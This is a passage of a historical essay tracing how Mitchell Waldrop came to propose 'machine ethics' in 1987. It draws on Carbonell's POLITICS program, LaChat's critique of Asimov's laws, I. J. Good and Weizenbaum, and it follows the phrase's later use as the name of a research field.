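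In *The Counterplanning Process*, Carbonell (1979) showed what happened when he gave the program the goals of a conservative American and a one-sentence news item saying that Congress was expected to approve the Panama Canal treaty.

1. POLITICS matched the sentence to a stored outline of how a parliament votes. It inferred that the treaty would come into force and that the United States would hand control of the Canal Zone to Panama.
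2. It compared this result with the American goals. The main ones were to contain communism and, as a means to that, to keep a strong national defence. It found that the treaty would reduce American military strength and make it harder to deter Russia.
3. It also had a goal for Russia, which was to dominate the world. From this it constructed a scenario in which Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, whom it classed as a communist, let Russia control the canal.
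4. It looked for a way to prevent the scenario, and answered that Congress should vote against the treaty.

Carbonell could turn the program into a liberal by changing the goals and keeping the same reasoning procedure. World peace then became the main aim of both the United States and the Soviet Union, and humanitarian goals ranked above a strong defence. Losing a militarily valuable canal would then matter much less, and POLITICS would have no Russian plan for world domination from which to build its scenario, so it would presumably have given a different answer.

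This probably appealed to Waldrop because, if political goals could guide a program's reasoning, ethical goals might too, and nobody would have to write a separate rule for every situation. He said only that this might very well be possible.

The example also shows that such a program's advice depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. Carbonell's two ideologies differed on what the Soviet Union wanted, which is a question of fact. A program with admirable values could still give terrible advice if it had a false belief about its opponent. POLITICS was poorly protected against this because it had no absolute measure of how likely a scenario was and could determine only that some plans would make it more or less likely.

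A fixed ranking can also help an opponent. POLITICS had about forty general strategies for dealing with conflict, and one was to threaten something the other side valued more than its current goal. In Carbonell's example, a prisoner persuades a guard, truthfully or not, that he is about to blow up the prison. The guard wants to stay alive more than he wants to prevent an escape, so the prisoner gets a chance to escape. Carbonell meant this as a model of how people behave, but the trick should work at least as well on a machine. Anyone who knew that the machine ranked saving lives above everything else could interrupt its other work by inventing a danger.

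Carbonell thought that AI had neglected the question of how a program comes to have goals. In *Where Do Goals Come From*, Carbonell (1982) complained that a typical program did nothing until somebody, such as the programmer, gave it a goal. It then pursued only that goal and went back to idling. A program planning how to stack blocks would not put the job aside in an emergency. This supports Waldrop's view that a machine's purposes come from people, at least for the programs of the time.

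Carbonell wanted programs to generate their own goals, and he began by listing the sources of human goals, including hunger, curiosity, jealousy and stamp collecting. He counted living by a society's ethics among the goals people learn from others, by observation or direct instruction. He gave only a few examples of these learned goals and left a fuller list to anthropologists and social psychologists. Carbonell, whose work Waldrop chose, therefore had a place for ethics in his scheme but had not yet worked out how a program would acquire it.

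### The hard part

Waldrop admitted that the hard part would be "formulating precisely what those concepts ought to be". In the Panama example, POLITICS recorded the treaty's effect on American military strength as a change of minus two. A program with ethical goals would need a similarly precise way to represent harm, unfairness or a broken promise, and people who agree that these things are bad often disagree about how bad they are.

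Asimov's laws are themselves a small hierarchy, and the problems start with the first law. Michael LaChat, who taught at a Methodist theological school in Ohio, had examined the laws in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, published in the same magazine in the summer of 1986. He pointed out that the first law combines a duty not to do harm with a duty to prevent it. A robot that could save one person only by injuring another would break the law whatever it did. The duty to prevent harm also has no obvious limit, and LaChat asked whether all robots should go to Pakistan, where they might do the most good.

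He thought the philosopher W. D. Ross had a better list of duties, which included keeping promises, telling the truth, justice, gratitude and making amends. Ross held that avoiding harm was generally more binding than doing good, but otherwise left people to resolve conflicts between duties by their perception of the case. This gives a programmer few rules to encode, though it may be wise advice for people. LaChat suspected that no hierarchy of principles could adequately capture moral choice. If he was right, Carbonell's method would fail for ethics even if everybody agreed on the concepts.

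The statistician I. J. Good (1986) proposed instead, in *Ethical machines*, that a machine might derive ethical principles by analysing how people behave and how they talk about morals, without anyone having to solve every philosophical problem beforehand. This avoids having to define the principles, but somebody would still have to choose whose behaviour and arguments the machine learned from.

Waldrop thought the work was worthwhile in itself. People had examined right and wrong through religion and philosophy for thousands of years, but now they would have to explain themselves to something that knew nothing about them. He compared the computer to the proverbial Martian. He also compared it to a mirror, because the more people explained, the better they might understand themselves.

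This idea has some merit. The experts at Digital often discovered what they knew only when they saw R1 get a configuration wrong. But they could agree on which configurations were wrong. In ethics, two people might draw opposite lessons from the same decision by a machine, so the machine would probably be most useful for showing them where they disagreed.

### From researchers' conduct to machines' values

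In Austin in 1984, Waldrop had used Frankenstein as a name for public fears about lost jobs, privacy and control, and he asked AI researchers to "get out in front" of them by thinking about the effects of their work and taking a position. By starting the 1987 essay with Asimov, he moved closer to the usual meaning of Frankenstein, in which the danger comes from the creation itself. The remedy also changed, since Asimov's engineers had built theirs into the robot.

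His treatment of rigid machines changed less. He had told the researchers that AI programs could be "rigid and constraining", but also that AI could help make computers extremely flexible. He therefore already saw rigidity and flexibility as designers' choices. In the essay, he extends this idea from how a machine behaves to its purposes.

The closest forerunner of the 1987 claim is a fear Waldrop had reported from Asimov's seminar, that the people who wrote teaching programs would control children's minds. This was already a worry about values in software, but those who held it imagined a manipulative power behind the program. Three years later Waldrop stated a broader version as his own opinion, that even a well-meaning programmer could put values into a machine without noticing.

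Waldrop had left weapons out of his 1984 list of harms, though other people came closest to the essay's central claim when discussing military AI. In December 1984, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had made much the same point about designers' assumptions, and Waldrop put "assumptions" beside "values" and "purposes". But they wanted to keep AI out of the gravest decisions, so machine ethics would not have satisfied them. Excellent values would not have stopped a program from mistaking the moon over Thule for a missile attack. David Parnas's objection to "Star Wars" also applies, because even with a list of ethical goals there is no way to test whether the software will follow them in a real battle.

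Waldrop's emphasis did move from the conduct of researchers to the values inside machines, but in the essay people still have to decide what those values should be. That task is more exact than taking a public position. It had a small precedent in Austin, where he told the audience that AI was "about giving operational definitions for things" and challenged them to produce one for a good news story. In 1987 he was, in effect, asking for operational definitions of right and wrong.

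The change may come partly from the occasion. The organisers had asked him to speak briefly about expectations of AI, and he may have held his views for years without a suitable place to write about them. His silence about machine values in 1984 is therefore only weak evidence that he had not yet thought of them.

### Did the reporting shape the essay?

Waldrop's reporting almost certainly shaped the essay in a general way. He had no training in computing, so he presumably learned much of what he knew about AI by reporting on it. That would explain how he knew enough to write the book, but not why he reached this particular conclusion, which other reporters with similar material did not necessarily share.

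Carbonell's work is the most promising specific link between the reporting and the essay. Waldrop seems to have written about language understanding for *Science* in 1984, and Carbonell's POLITICS was a language-understanding program. Carbonell had also worked under Roger Schank, who spoke straight after Waldrop in Austin. If Carbonell's work appears in both that article and the essay, Waldrop reused some of his reporting. For now this is only plausible, because he could equally have found the work in Carbonell's own book.

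There is no documented case of the essay reusing a particular *Science* article. *Man-Made Minds* might settle whether it did. The book has an eighteen-page bibliography, according to the library catalogue entry *Man-made minds* (1987). A listing there for one of Waldrop's *Science* articles, or a note in the acknowledgements that a chapter began as one, would be much better evidence than similar themes.

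There is better evidence for Asimov's influence. Waldrop encountered the public's fears at Asimov's seminar in 1984, and his entry in a reference work, *Waldrop, M(orris) Mitchell*, lists the seminars among his activities until 1991, so he was connected with them throughout the period in which he must have written the book. The worry about teaching programs came from the 1984 seminar, as did the participants' fascination with what AI might reveal about human thinking, which resembles his image of the mirror. But Asimov's laws were the obvious starting point for anyone writing about ethical robots, and LaChat discussed them without any connection to the seminars.

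Waldrop could also have found the main questions in well-known books. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed how much responsibility to give machines. He argued that an intelligent machine should not be allowed to do some things, especially where human emotions were involved. In *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?*, a 1984 review of seven books on computers in Christianity Today, the reviewer called Weizenbaum's probably the most quoted of them and the most controversial in AI circles. Anyone covering the field would eventually have come across his argument. Waldrop's proposal differs because he wanted to put values into the machines as well as ask which jobs they should have.

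Pamela McCorduck had written about Frankenstein in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI. As LaChat reports, she thought the story combined nearly all the psychological, moral and social elements of that history. She contrasted a "Hebraic" fear of making artificial minds with a "Hellenic" fascination and openness. Waldrop's use of Frankenstein in Austin was more practical and mostly concerned jobs and privacy, so it only slightly resembles hers.

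LaChat's article, published in *AI Magazine* less than a year before Waldrop's essay, is the closest match. LaChat discussed Frankenstein and Asimov's laws, asked whether a machine could make moral decisions, and concluded that the attempt would teach people about themselves. He also compared wiring a robot for morality with bringing up children.

But LaChat was mainly interested in whether it would be moral to create an artificial person at all. He compared AI with medical experiments on human subjects and argued that the project was immoral on the face of it, since nobody could guarantee the new person a tolerable life. Waldrop was concerned with the values in any intelligent machine, including one that nobody would call a person. The dates also make borrowing less likely, because a book published in 1987 may well have been mostly finished by the summer of 1986.

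### The book's reception and the phrase "machine ethics"

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for *The Scientist*, David King discussed *Man-Made Minds* together with *Machines and Intelligence*, in which Stuart Goldkind examined arguments that AI was impossible. King introduced both books as summaries of the continuing debate over what AI was and whether it could exist. He joked that software promoted for its AI might need a label warning that the science behind it might be impossible. King opened with the question that divided people in 1987, whether AI was possible, while Waldrop's call for machine ethics started from the assumption that the machines would work.

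The essay is now best known for the phrase "machine ethics." An older version of Wikipedia's article says that the first use of the phrase "seems to be" Waldrop's. The caution is appropriate, because it is very hard to prove that nobody put two common words together earlier. Good's title shows that the idea was not Waldrop's alone.

The phrase later became the name of a research field. In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics, whose organisers observed that earlier work on technology and ethics had mostly dealt with whether people use machines responsibly. They wanted to add an ethical dimension to the machines themselves, much as Waldrop had proposed eighteen years before. They also hoped, as he had, that the work would expose problems in existing ethical theories. Anderson and Anderson (2007) wrote in *Machine Ethics*, an article for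 *AI Magazine*, that the subject would need ethicists as well as AI researchers, because people don't become experts in ethics just by making ethical decisions every day.
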